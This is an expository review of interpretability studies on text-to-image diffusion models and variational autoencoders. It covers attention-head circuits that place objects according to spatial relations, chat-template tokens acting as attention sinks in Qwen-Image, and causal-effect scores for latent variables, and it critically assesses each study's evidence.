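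The following example uses invented numbers for "red square above blue circle". Suppose the match with "above" is 3 in the top row, 0 in the middle and −3 in the bottom row, and that the other four words score 0 everywhere. Softmax then gives "above" a weight of 0.83 at the top, 0.20 in the middle and 0.01 at the bottom. The head multiplies the value it computes from "above" by this weight and adds the result to the image token:

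$$x_s\;\to\;x_s+w_s\,v_{\text{above}},$$

where $w_s$ is the weight at position $s$ and $v_{\text{above}}$ is what the head writes for the word. Every position receives the same list of numbers, but at different strengths. Wang and colleagues call this a tag. It marks the top of the grid as the place for the first object.

In layer 4, L4H3 computes its queries from the tagged tokens. A stronger tag makes the query match the key for "square" better, so the head copies mostly from "square" only where the tag is strong. If the tag adds four times its strength to the match score, "square" scores 3.3 at the top and about 0.04 at the bottom. If the other four words again score 0, "square" gets 87% of the attention at the top and 21% at the bottom. Later layers turn the copied information into the outline of a square.

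If the prompt were "blue circle above red square", L2H8 would produce the same gradient, but L4H3 would have to copy from "circle" at the top. Because the random numbers for "square" are the same in both prompts, L4H3 presumably uses the position code in its key to distinguish the first shape word from the second, although the researchers did not isolate this part of the match.

The gradient also leaves some of the placement unexplained. "Above" describes where the square is relative to the circle, but the gradient favours the top of the canvas wherever the circle is. The finished square also occupies only a small part of the broad area the gradient covers. As denoising proceeds, L2H8's attention narrows towards the square, so something must feed the square's emerging position back to the head. The starting noise and the self-attention layers probably contribute, but the traced path includes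 neither.

### Tests of the two heads

The researchers ablated single heads by removing what each head copies from words of one type. When they removed L2H8's attention to relation words, relation accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. Doing the same to other heads had almost no effect. When they removed L4H3's attention to shape words, shape accuracy fell from 90% to 76%, and ablating other heads again made little difference.

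Half of the relation accuracy seems to remain after the first ablation, but much of that is probably due to chance. By a rough calculation, two shapes positioned with the same random placement as in the training images would satisfy the lenient criterion about 30% of the time. If the ablation test used that criterion, as the paper's main results do, then L2H8 accounts for almost all of the model's ability to arrange objects.

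The result for L4H3 is weaker, because 76% is far above the one-third that a model would score by drawing two different shapes at random. Other heads must also supply information about shape, perhaps as backups for one another. Ablating several of them together would be the obvious next test.

According to this account, L4H3 depends on the tag to find the right place, so the two heads should work in sequence. To test the connection, Wang and colleagues built artificial image tokens from the position codes and L2H8's output, and fed them directly to L4H3. The tagged positions attended to "square", but the pattern was weak when the tokens contained only the position codes.

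The result shows that L2H8's output is enough to direct L4H3's attention when nothing else is present. In the full model, other heads and feed-forward layers also write to the tokens before they reach L4H3, but the artificial tokens omit these contributions. Path patching could test the link under normal conditions by removing L2H8's output only from L4H3's input. If the model then misplaced the square while everything else that depends on L2H8 stayed the same, the path would be necessary as well as sufficient.

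The result may turn out to be more complicated, because ablating L2H8 damaged the arrangement but left the shapes mostly correct. So L4H3, or the heads that share its role, can still assign one shape to each object without the tag. Some other signal must be separating the two objects, perhaps from the heads that tag the second one.

Despite these gaps, the path fits the definition of a circuit better than anything found in GAN generators, because it has identified components, a tested connection and a stated role for each part. But it includes only attention heads, and the feed-forward layers could be essential for turning "square" into an outline. The path also doesn't explain how the square becomes red. The researchers did not ablate everything outside the two heads, so there is no faithfulness score.

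Similar relation heads also appeared in two smaller models with random embeddings. The smallest model, the one that failed to learn the task, had none.

### Finding relation heads from the weights

Because the gradient depends only on weights and fixed codes, researchers can search for relation heads without generating any images. Wang and colleagues compute each head's map of matches for a relation and compare it with an ideal ramp, which rises steadily in the direction of that relation. After subtracting the average from each, they calculate

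$$\rho=\frac{\langle\bar\Phi,\bar T\rangle}{\|\bar\Phi\|\,\|\bar T\|},$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the head's map and $\bar T$ is the ramp. A value of 1 means that the two have the same pattern, and −1 means that the map slopes the opposite way. For example, a column of matches of 2, 1, −1 and −2 compared with a ramp of 3, 1, −1 and −3 gives 14/(√10 × √20), or 0.99. The head's final score is the average over all eight relations.

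This measure ignores the gradient's size, so a head with a perfectly shaped but tiny gradient would score as well as L2H8. The researchers therefore used two other measures that account for size. The method also treats the position code as if it were the whole query, although by layer 2 the tokens contain a lot of other information. The scores can only suggest candidates, and Wang and colleagues say that ablation has to confirm them.

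In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) independently found a similar gradient in models that do the reverse task. They trained small encoders to match images with captions. Each image was a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, and a caption for two objects had the form "X is on the left of Y". In a one-layer version of the image encoder, one head attended mostly to the object on the right, whatever it was.

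To find out why, they split each token into its content $E$ and its position code $P$. The match between tokens then has four parts:

$$(E+P)\,W\,(E+P)^{T}=EWE^{T}+EWP^{T}+PWE^{T}+PWP^{T},$$

where $W$ combines the query and key weights. The second part, which multiplies content by position, rose steadily from left to right. When the researchers set it to zero, the model's ability to tell left from right fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. Models that failed on new pairs of objects had no such gradient. Yamamoto and colleagues studied a tiny one-dimensional task, but their result makes it less likely that the gradient in L2H8 is a peculiarity of PixArt or of image generation.

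### The circuit with T5

The same grouping of attention showed no clear relation head in the model trained with T5. *Poster at NEMI 2025 Workshop on Circuit underlying relational object generation* (Wang, August 2025) concluded that the head emerges with random embeddings but not with T5, and that T5 models learn relations much less reliably. The later paper found instead that the T5 model was almost as accurate as the one trained with random embeddings and did have a relation head, which the search had missed because it looked for attention to the relation word.

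Wang and colleagues found the actual source by blocking attention from the image tokens to one text token at a time. Hiding the relation word had little effect on the image. Hiding the first shape word reduced relation accuracy by 15%, and hiding the second reduced accuracy on shapes, colour assignment and relations by about 50%. Hiding the end-of-sentence token ruined the image.

T5 mixes information between words, so its embedding of "circle" in "red square above blue circle" also encodes that something is above the circle. The relation score drops when the second shape word is masked, but this is only weak evidence that the model uses that information. The score requires both objects to be correct, so it drops whenever the second shape is missing.

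A better test changes the relation inside the embedding and leaves the shape alone. The researchers modelled the embedding of the second shape word as a sum:

$$V^*_{\text{shape2}}\approx V_{\text{shape2}}+V_{\text{color2}}+V_{\text{shape1}}+V_{\text{rel}}.$$

They estimated the parts from many prompts. The vector for "lower left", for example, is roughly the average embedding over all prompts with that relation, minus the average over all prompts. The relation accounted for 12% of the variation in T5's embeddings and 21% after the transformer applied its learned conversion to them. The second shape's share fell from 37.5% to 15%. The transformer had apparently learned to amplify the relation.

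For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they then replaced the embedding of "square" with

$$V^*_{\text{square}}-V_{\text{lower left}}+3\,V_{\text{lower right}}.$$

The circle moved to the lower right of the square, and the shapes and colours stayed the same. This is good causal evidence that the model takes the relation from the embedding of "square", since the phrase for the relation was still "lower left". But the edit adds the new relation at three times its normal strength, which may produce an embedding that T5 never would. The researchers illustrate the effect with examples and don't report how often the edit works at normal strength.

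The researchers ran the weight-based search with these relation vectors in place of relation words and found a head, L3H7, whose matches form the expected gradients. So the T5 model also turns a relation into a gradient over the image, but it gets the relation from a shape word. The evidence for L3H7 comes from its weights and attention maps rather than from ablation, and the researchers did not trace its output to a second head.

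In a follow-up paper, *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, Li and Wang studied a six-layer T5 model with 36 cross-attention heads. Ablating head L0H0 reduced relation accuracy from 84% to 35%. Ablating both L0H0 and L1H2 reduced accuracy by 64 percentage points, about nine more than the sum of their separate effects, so each head partly compensates for the loss of the other. No other head they tested had a notable joint effect with these two.

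The second stage, which gives each object its colour and shape, was spread over layer 2. Ablating that layer's heads had almost no effect unless layer 0 was also ablated, in which case colour and shape became much less accurate. Measuring only relation accuracy would have missed this stage. L4H3's function may also be spread over several heads, which could explain its weak result.

Li and Wang also tracked the circuit during training. The heads' gradients strengthened rapidly between epochs 750 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and relation accuracy rose about 200 epochs later.

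### One extra word

The two circuits give similar results on prompts worded like the training captions. Those captions contain "the" in phrases such as "to the left of", but never directly before a shape. Wang and colleagues tested prompts that put "the" there. The table gives relation accuracy for the largest models, including one trained with CLIP's text encoder. The prompts in the first row are worded like the training captions.

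| Form of the prompt | Random embeddings | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle | 84.3% | 80.8% | 75.9% |
| square is above the circle | 86.2% | 49.8% | 78.2% |
| square above circle | 82.3% | 60.8% | 76.2% |
| square above the circle | 84.2% | 40.0% | 76.8% |
| the square is above the circle | 83.3% | 52.9% | 79.4% |

Adding one "the" to the prompt reduced the T5 model's accuracy on spatial relations from 81% to 50%, while its accuracy on shapes rose from 86% to 92%. On average, the first shape was about 34 pixels too far left relative to the second.

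The circuit explains this error. Inserting "the" changes T5's embedding of the second shape word, and the change points partly along the directions for relations on the left and against the direction for "right". L3H7 responds as it would to a prompt for a position further left. The match between the head's gradients and the ideal ramps fell from about 0.98 to 0.45. With random embeddings, inserting "the" can't change the vectors for "above" or "circle", so L2H8 gets nearly the same input as before.

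Wang and colleagues conclude that taking both the relation and the object from one embedding makes a model fragile. But the CLIP model was also most sensitive to the second shape word and hardly needed the relation word, and ablating two heads in its first layer made the arrangement of the shapes close to random. Yet adding "the" to the prompt did it no harm. Reading the relation from a shape word therefore isn't enough to make a model fragile. The extra word must also move the embedding along a direction that the relation head responds to, which it does in T5 and apparently doesn't in CLIP.

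The narrow training captions must also contribute to this weakness. A model trained on captions with and without "the" would have had to learn to ignore the change the word makes to the embedding. Large text-to-image models train on far more varied text, so they may never develop the weakness.

### Larger models

The researchers tried their methods on one pretrained model, PixArt-Sigma, which was poor at the task. Only eight of 30 object pairs gave results good enough to study, partly because the model tends to put certain objects on one side regardless of the prompt. They then masked the words of the prompt the model followed most accurately, "A dog is on the left of a human". Most of the spatial information came from the relation phrase and some from the nouns.

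The weight-based search picked out three heads, but the researchers did not report ablating them. This shows that the search can be run on a pretrained model, but not that these heads place the dog. The masking result also fits poorly with the comparison between text encoders, because PixArt-Sigma uses T5 and so, by analogy with the toy model, should depend mainly on the nouns.

Spingarn and colleagues provide stronger evidence that large models don't simply copy the toy T5 circuit. They replaced each word's embedding with its average over unrelated sentences in which the word occupies the same position. This average preserves the word's meaning and position but removes information about the surrounding words. In "red square above blue circle", the embedding of "circle" would no longer contain information about "above".

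If a model relied on that information, its arrangements should become random. On GenEval's test of positions, Stable Diffusion 3 fell only from 27.8% to 23.8%, and FLUX Schnell rose from 31.6% to 36.3%. Both use T5 together with CLIP. FLUX.2 Klein, which uses the language model Qwen3, fell from 62.4% to 55.8%, and it fell much further, from 92.7% to 58.9%, on prompts that only asked for two objects. The first two models' position scores were low to begin with and had little room to fall, but the results suggest that these models work out most relations from separate words, as the toy model with random embeddings does, though they may use quite different heads.

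Spingarn and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which a diffusion transformer and a U-Net learned to draw pairs of coloured shapes from T5 embeddings, then switched both models to the averaged embeddings. A vision-language model judged the new images at least as faithful to the prompt as the originals in 68% of cases for the transformer and 26% for the U-Net. This transformer had trained on T5, like the one that failed when "the" appeared, but it mostly didn't need the context that T5 adds. The task was easier, with only left and right as relations, and the measure was different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they make it doubtful that the text encoder alone determines which circuit a model learns.

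The conclusion matters for how to improve image generators. Wang and colleagues suggest that better text encoders might help with spatial relations more than changes to the diffusion transformer would. Spingarn and colleagues argue for improving the image model, because it already does most of the interpreting of the sentence. Tracing the relation heads in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX would be a more direct test than comparing benchmark scores. It would also be harder, because joint attention lets a relation reach the image through other tokens. For example, *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the heads in Qwen-Image that attend directly to the prompt have little causal effect.

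## How object identity travels through Qwen-Image

The heads in Qwen-Image that attend most to the prompt seem to do little for the finished picture, so the model must have some other way to turn the word "apple" into a picture of one. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, by researchers at Nanjing University and Alibaba, proposes that the object's identity passes through five formatting tokens. In the first block of the diffusion transformer, image tokens copy the identity from the prompt. In the second block, the formatting tokens copy it from the image tokens. In later blocks, the image tokens copy it back.

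Alibaba's Qwen-Image is far larger than the models that contain the two-head circuit for spatial relations. It has 60 blocks with 24 attention heads each, or 1,440 in total. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor with a newer text encoder and the same general type of diffusion transformer.

### Tokens left over from a chat format

Qwen-Image's text encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the developers chose it partly because it already represents language and images in compatible ways. Chat models like this one take input formatted as a conversation, with special tokens marking the start and end of each turn, so Qwen-Image puts every prompt in a fixed chat template. The template starts with a system message asking for a description of the image's colours, shapes and so on, followed by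 the prompt as the user's turn and then the opening of the assistant's turn.

Qwen-Image discards everything before the prompt and passes the rest to the diffusion transformer. For "An apple", that leaves two prompt tokens and five template tokens: the marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, the marker that begins a new turn, the word "assistant", and another line break.

To find out how much attention each group of tokens receives, the researchers calculated

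$$m_K=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{j\in K}A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, $I$ is the set of image tokens and $K$ is the group in question. For "An apple", averaged over all heads and sampled steps, image tokens gave 23% of their attention to the template and 2% to the prompt. In one head, the template received 99.8%.

Attention sinks are tokens that attract a lot of attention but seem to contain little information. They can arise because softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to put its attention somewhere. The table shows how the sink in Qwen-Image changes with prompt length.

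| Prompts | Average prompt tokens | Template's share of attention to text | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An apple" | 2 | 92% | 4.6 times |
| GenEval | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image-Bench (in Chinese) | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
| DPG-Bench (long and detailed) | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |

A single template token always receives much more attention than a single prompt token. But when the prompt is long, it receives more attention in total than the template, so the paper's statement that most attention to text goes to the template holds only for short prompts. All the experiments on the path itself used short prompts.

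### How the template tokens get their content

The template comes after the prompt, so the text encoder could have stored a summary of the prompt in the template's tokens. To test this, the researchers combined the prompt tokens from one prompt with the template tokens from another. The image still showed the object named in the first prompt, with only minor changes elsewhere.

They then averaged the template tokens over 100 GenEval prompts and used this average for 40 other prompts. The median similarity to the original images was 0.99, where 1 means that an image encoder represents two images identically. The mean was 0.93 because a few images changed drastically. Some showed a portrait of a person instead of the requested object, as also happens when the prompt is empty. Classifier-free guidance corrected most of these failures. The template tokens therefore contain very little about the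 object when they enter the diffusion transformer, so if they hold its identity later, they must acquire it there.

For the next experiments, the researchers used a version of the model distilled to make images in two steps, but ran it for only one step. They blocked the template tokens' attention to either the prompt or the image, first in block 1, then in blocks 1 and 2, and so on. Blocking attention to the prompt left the apple largely intact. Blocking attention to the image had little effect in block 1 alone, but destroyed the apple in blocks 1 and 2 together.

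The researchers' explanation is that the image tokens are still pure noise when block 1 begins, so the template tokens have nothing to copy from them. By block 2, the image tokens have attended to the prompt and contain the apple's identity, which the template tokens can then copy.

This is good evidence that the template tokens need early input from the image, but not directly from the prompt. It is weaker evidence that this input is the object's identity. Without that input, the template tokens have off-distribution activations, and the image tokens copy from them in the later blocks. That could ruin the apple even if the template tokens never represented an apple.

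The link from the prompt to the image in block 1 is also an inference, because the experiment changed only what the template tokens received. One could test it directly by stopping the image tokens from attending to the prompt from block 2 onwards. If the apple still appeared, a single block of direct access to the prompt would be enough.

### Turning an apple into a banana

The main evidence that the template passes the object's identity back to the image comes from an experiment with two runs, one for "An apple" and one for "A banana". The researchers replaced the queries, keys and values of more and more heads in the apple run with those from the banana run, adding heads in two different orders.

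When they replaced heads starting with those that attended most to the prompt, no banana appeared and the picture drifted towards the default portrait. When they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt, the apple became a banana after they had replaced about 18% of the 1,440 heads. They concluded that a head's attention to the prompt is a poor guide to whether it carries the object, and took this as a first sign that the template tokens hold the object's identity.

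The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow. Copying a head's queries, keys and values for all tokens replaces its output at every token, including the image tokens. Also, a head that attends little to the prompt doesn't necessarily attend to the template. About 75% of the attention from image tokens went to other image tokens for "An apple". A head with 1% of its attention on the prompt, 4% on the template and 95% on the image would come early in the successful order, and transplanting it would mostly copy image content from the banana run.

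An experiment in the paper's appendix distinguishes between the two possibilities. The researchers transplanted the queries, keys and values of one group of text tokens, rather than whole heads, in a growing number of blocks. Transplanting the template tokens' values, queries and keys in only some of the blocks changed the picture drastically, while doing the same for the prompt tokens changed almost nothing until nearly all the blocks were included. Neither transplant produced a banana, even across every block. At most, they pushed the picture towards the default.

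If the image tokens got the object's identity mainly from the template, a template from the banana run should have produced a banana. The researchers accept that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, carry part of the identity. Their results show that the model needs normal template tokens to draw the apple, but not that these tokens determine which object it draws. The template may still have carried "banana" but conflicted with the image tokens, which still carried "apple". One test would be to remove the object's identity from the image tokens too, for example by replacing their activations in an early block with an average over many objects. If the banana template then produced a banana, it would have to contain the identity.

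*Padding Tone* (2025) ran a similar test on padding tokens in FLUX, the meaningless tokens that fill a prompt up to a fixed length. Before every attention block and at every step, the researchers replaced either the padding tokens or the prompt tokens with tokens from a run whose prompt was only padding. The table gives CLIP scores for the resulting images.

| Text tokens kept from the original run | Match with the prompt | Similarity to the original image |
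|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Prompt only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The text encoder had put almost no information about the picture into the padding, so the padding must have acquired it inside the diffusion transformer. For the prompt "two dogs writing poetry", the padding alone preserved several visual features but not the writing. The researchers suggest that padding stores additional visual detail, while the meaning stays mainly in the prompt tokens. FLUX provides clearer evidence that empty tokens can pass information to the image, but these tokens don't seem to be the main source of the object's identity. Running the same test on Qwen-Image's template tokens would show how much they can convey without the prompt tokens.

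### Early, middle and late blocks

Of the roughly 270 heads that produced the banana, 89 were in the first ten blocks, 96 in the middle forty and 85 in the last ten. Transplanting only the early group changed the apple into a banana cleanly, and the reverse transplant worked too. Transplanting the middle group had almost no effect, and transplanting the late group produced a distorted banana. The researchers concluded that early blocks determine the identity, middle blocks carry it forward and late blocks refine it.

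The early result is the most informative. The late heads may just have carried over a nearly finished banana. Transplanting the middle group was a much weaker intervention, because it included only 10% of the heads in its blocks, compared with 37% for the early group. A fair comparison would transplant the same share of heads in each group.

The early result also fits poorly with the template being the main carrier of object identity. Image tokens' attention to each template token is close to zero in block 1, reaches half its later level only at block 11, and peaks around block 20. Image tokens therefore attend least to the template in the same ten blocks where a transplant most cleanly changes the object. The simpler explanation is that the early heads change the image tokens directly, though a small amount of attention could still be enough for the template to carry the object's identity.

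In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) set all of Qwen-Image's text tokens, including those from the template, to zero in one block at a time. This mattered mainly in the first and last few blocks. When the text was zeroed in a middle block, later blocks could repair most of the damage. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 were more vulnerable, especially in the first 20 blocks. Qwen-Image's image tokens apparently carry enough information for the model to get through a middle block without any text.

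### What one step of a distilled model can show

Running the model for a single step keeps the experiments simple, but most people who use the undistilled model run it for dozens of steps. The two versions distribute their attention in nearly the same way. On GenEval prompts, the template received 77% of the attention to text in the distilled version's normal two-step runs, compared with 76% in the original Qwen-Image. This comparison doesn't measure what the heads copy or how the picture depends on it.

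The path may follow this order only in the first step. From the second step on, the image tokens already contain a rough apple when they enter block 1. The text tokens are reset to the encoder's output at the start of each step, so the template tokens could copy the apple from the image immediately, before information from the prompt reaches the image in that step. The image tokens may also no longer need to get the object's identity from any text token.

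One-step experiments probably cover the part of generation that determines the object, since Mazur and colleagues could remove a cat from FLUX Schnell's pictures only by intervening in the early steps. How long this part lasts depends on the model. In their feature graphs for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image's share of the contributions rose only to 64% by the last step they examined, compared with about 94% in the two FLUX models, so text remained important for longer. Nobody has built such graphs for Qwen-Image.

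Guidance may matter too. Distilled models usually run without it, and when the researchers used guidance in the experiment with averaged template tokens, most of the collapses into a portrait disappeared. Some of the damage in the one-step experiments might also be less severe in normal use. Repeating the masking experiment over a full run with guidance would require no new method.

### Removing heads to save computation

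The researchers used their findings to reduce the computation Qwen-Image needs. They ranked the heads by their attention to the prompt and removed the highest-ranked ones during the last 80% of the denoising steps. Removing 360 of the 1,440 heads this way reduces computation in the attention layers by 0.8 × 360/1,440, or 20%, but doesn't reduce it in the feed-forward layers.

GenEval checks whether the requested objects appear, with the right counts, colours and positions. The preference score comes from HPSv3, a model trained to predict which images people like.

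| Heads removed | Chosen by | GenEval | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| 216 | Most attention to the prompt | 75.8 | 9.47 |
| 288 | Most attention to the prompt | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| 360 | Most attention to the prompt | 74.7 | 8.76 |
| 288 | Most attention to the template | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| 288 | Random selection | 51.3 | 4.86 |

Removing 360 heads lowered the GenEval score by only 1.4 points, but the preference score fell from 9.56 to 8.76, since people also care about how a picture looks. The researchers prefer to remove 216 heads, which cuts attention computation by 12% and barely changes either score.

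The results support the claim that the prompt-reading heads aren't needed in late steps. The researchers also call these heads "causally inert", which is too strong. Transplanting them didn't produce a banana, but it did make the apple disappear. The pruning test also left them in place during the first 20% of steps, when the model is most sensitive.

The comparison between the rankings is harder to reconcile with the template path. Removing the heads that attend most to the template did more harm than removing the prompt-reading heads, as the path predicts, but removing random heads did far more harm than either. A random selection includes many heads that move information within the image, and ablating even a small fraction of those turned the picture into a mosaic of unrelated patches. In late steps, then, the heads that attend to the template or the prompt seem to matter less than the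 average head. Removing template heads only in the first few steps would better test whether they maintain the object's identity.

### Attention sinks in other image generators

Chat templates also act as sinks in other models. In FLUX.2, which uses a different language model as its encoder, the template received 92% of the attention to text on GenEval prompts. FLUX.2 also keeps the system message, and the most attended text token was often the word "that" in this message. This token comes before the prompt, and tokens in a standard language model receive no information from later ones, so it can't contain anything about the requested object when it enters the diffusion transformer. In Krea-2-Turbo, the template's share was 67%. Head transplants gave similar results in both models, but with the same ambiguity about what they copy.

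A sink can also have little effect on whether a picture matches its prompt. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3, which has no chat template. For each head and step, they found the token that received the most attention and prevented the head from attending to it. In layer 12, this token normally received about 9.5% of all attention. Blocking it lowered the average CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, by 0.0005, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Blocking the top token in three layers, or the top five in one layer, made no meaningful difference either.

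The pictures did look different, though. In a stricter test that blocked the same token in every head of the layer, the visual difference from the original image was 0.35 on the LPIPS measure, compared with 0.05 when a random token was blocked. The comparison controls for the number of blocked tokens but not for how much attention they receive. With more than 4,000 tokens in the sequence, a random token gets about 0.02% of the attention on average, so blocking it was bound to change the image less. When Wu and Summa blocked 10 or 50 sinks, a preference score also fell more than when they blocked random tokens, while the match with the prompt remained stable.

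Wu and Summa conclude that sinks aren't necessary for an image to match its prompt. This seems to contradict the claim that sinks in Qwen-Image maintain the object's identity, but the two results are compatible if the model needs intact sink tokens early on and doesn't depend on them in any single later layer. The Qwen-Image experiments disrupted the template tokens from the first block onwards, whereas Wu and Summa blocked sinks in one layer or three, so the image tokens could have obtained the same information elsewhere. They found that nearly all the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 were text tokens, but did not determine whether these were padding, punctuation or words that describe the picture.

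In a second paper, *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, with Infinity-2B, which builds an image from a single coarse token through increasingly fine grids. In the diffusion models, the sinks were often at the boundary between text and image or in a corner of the image. Only 3 to 5% of heads concentrated strongly on a single token. The researchers intervened on the 50 most concentrated heads in three ways. The table gives the average change across four scores for image quality and agreement with the prompt.

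| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing attention to the sinks | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Setting the sinks' values to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Removing the heads | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

The small effects in the first two rows agree with Wu and Summa's results for diffusion models. Removing three frequent sink tokens from FLUX.1 throughout denoising lowered its GenEval score only from 67.1 to 64.8. In Infinity-2B, removing the first token from the start of generation lowered the score from 64.6 to 11.4, but removing it only from the fourth grid onwards lowered the score by less than two points. Unlike a formatting token, that token has real content, because it represents the whole picture at its coarsest scale. Even so, the pattern resembles the one in Qwen-Image, where disrupting the template early did much more damage than one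 would expect from the late steps.

The two papers conflict on the effect of removing attention heads. In Z-Image, removing the 50 heads with the strongest sinks lowered GenEval by 3.2 points, while removing random heads lowered it by 2.2. In Qwen-Image, removing the heads that attended most to the template did much less harm than removing random ones. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Li and colleagues selected Z-Image heads by their concentration on any single token, which could be an image token, and removed far fewer heads. The Qwen-Image heads were selected by their total attention to the template, and none were removed during the first 20% of steps. The Z-Image difference is also small, and its figure for random heads comes from only three selections.

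Work on register tokens suggests that Qwen-Image's template may also act like registers, which are extra tokens that engineers add to a transformer to give it somewhere to put information or surplus attention. Li and colleagues added one register to FLUX.1 and trained only that token. This raised the model's GenEval score from 67.1 to 68.9, although the register was the strongest attention sink in only about 0.5% of cases. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that registers improved image quality in models that work directly on pixels. The registers in those models developed unusually large activations, even though no image token had such activations before.

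*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) likewise found that tokens with extreme activations arise in diffusion models, and that controlling them improves generation. A register is a convenient place for such activations because its final state isn't included in the training loss, whereas every image token has to become part of a picture. The final states of Qwen-Image's template tokens aren't included either, so these tokens might serve a general function that the model needs for any object, such as absorbing surplus attention or storing information about the whole scene. That would explain why disrupting them destroys the apple and why copying them from another run doesn't produce a banana.

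## Circuit claims for variational autoencoders and a face diffusion model

The word "circuit" also appears in papers that never test a connection between two components. Three of them come from a group at the Indian Institute of Technology in Patna, two on variational autoencoders and one on a diffusion model that generates faces. All three go beyond correlation by including interventions, but these act on single numbers or whole layers.

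### Intervening on an autoencoder

An autoencoder's decoder rebuilds an image from a few numbers called latent variables. An experimenter can change one of these variables and see what happens to the output.

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked whether their group's findings on images also hold for tabular data. The image study, from May 2025, trained six kinds of autoencoder on five image datasets with three random seeds each, for a total of 90 models. The 2026 study trained 75 models, using five kinds of autoencoder and five datasets. Four were tables (on incomes, credit defaults, bank marketing and wine), and the fifth was dSprites, a set of simple shapes. Every model had ten latent variables.

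The researchers intervened at three levels:

- **Input:** They changed one group of inputs, such as the columns about education, and measured how far the latent variables moved.
- **Latent variable:** They moved one variable through a range of values and measured the change in the output.
- **Activation:** They copied an encoder layer's activations from one input's run into another's, or froze a layer at its original activations while the input changed.

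The main score, causal effect strength (CES), comes from the latent level:

$$\text{CES}(d)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{51}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{n}\big\|D(\tilde z_{d,t})-D(\mu)\big\|_1\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $\mu$ is the encoder's description of input $x$, and $n$ is the number of outputs. In the altered description $\tilde z_{d,t}$, variable $d$ equals its mean plus $t$ spreads, where $t$ takes 51 values from −3 to 3. If a variable's CES is 0.15, moving it changes each output by 0.15 on average.

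The image study had moved every variable from −3 to 3, whatever its normal range. If a variable has a standard deviation of 0.1, this takes it 30 standard deviations from its mean and gives the decoder an off-distribution activation. Measuring the change in standard deviations avoids this, although the correction may often be small because training pushes each variable towards a standard normal distribution. If a variable follows that distribution across the dataset, the variance of its means and its average variance around those means add up to about 1. The method uses the larger of the two corresponding standard deviations, which is then at least about 0.7.

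A variable can be important and still have a low CES. The VQ-VAE in the image study replaces its latent values with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. This step removes small changes, so the model's CES was near zero even though it reconstructed images well. Swapping one codebook entry for another would be a fairer intervention.

### Why a method that works on images fails on tables

The failure in the 2026 study concerns the β-VAE, a variant that multiplies the penalty on descriptions that stray from the bell curve by a factor β, here 4, to encourage each latent variable to represent one thing. In the image study, the β-VAE had a lower CES on dSprites than a standard autoencoder (5.0 against 8.2, on a different scale from the 2026 scores) but higher disentanglement (0.31 against 0.10). The same trade-off appeared on one other dataset. On the remaining three, the β-VAE did worse on both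 scores.

The table shows what happened in the 2026 study. Error is the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction.

| Data | CES, standard | CES, β-VAE | Error, standard | Error, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Credit defaults | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Bank marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Wine | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
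| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

On the income data, changing any of the β-VAE's latent variables had almost no effect, so the decoder had apparently learned not to use them. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the β-VAE's penalty, which limits how much information the latent variables can carry. A few latent variables can still describe an image under a strong penalty, because neighbouring pixels are largely redundant. The columns of a table are less redundant and carry very unequal amounts of information, so the penalty leaves the latent variables too little capacity to encode them.

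The number of outputs may also matter. A dSprites image has 4,096 pixels, while the tables have between 11 and about 100 columns. If the training loss sums the errors of all outputs, as is common, the same penalty has far more influence when training on a table than on an image. The researchers tried only one value of β. Testing several values on each dataset would show whether a weaker penalty prevents the collapse.

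The failure on tabular data therefore comes from a way of training autoencoders, and the interventions detected it. But it was already visible in the reconstruction error, which had a correlation of −0.886 with CES across the 75 models. Roy and colleagues don't regard poor reconstruction as a confound, because they argue that it is how the penalty weakens the latent variables. They also point out that CES still differs between models with similar errors.

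### How separate are the circuits?

Roy and colleagues define a circuit as a set of latent variables, together with the encoder pathways that carry information about one group of inputs to them. To measure how well separated these circuits are, they compute modularity:

$$M=1-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}\frac{H(R_{:,d})}{\log G},$$

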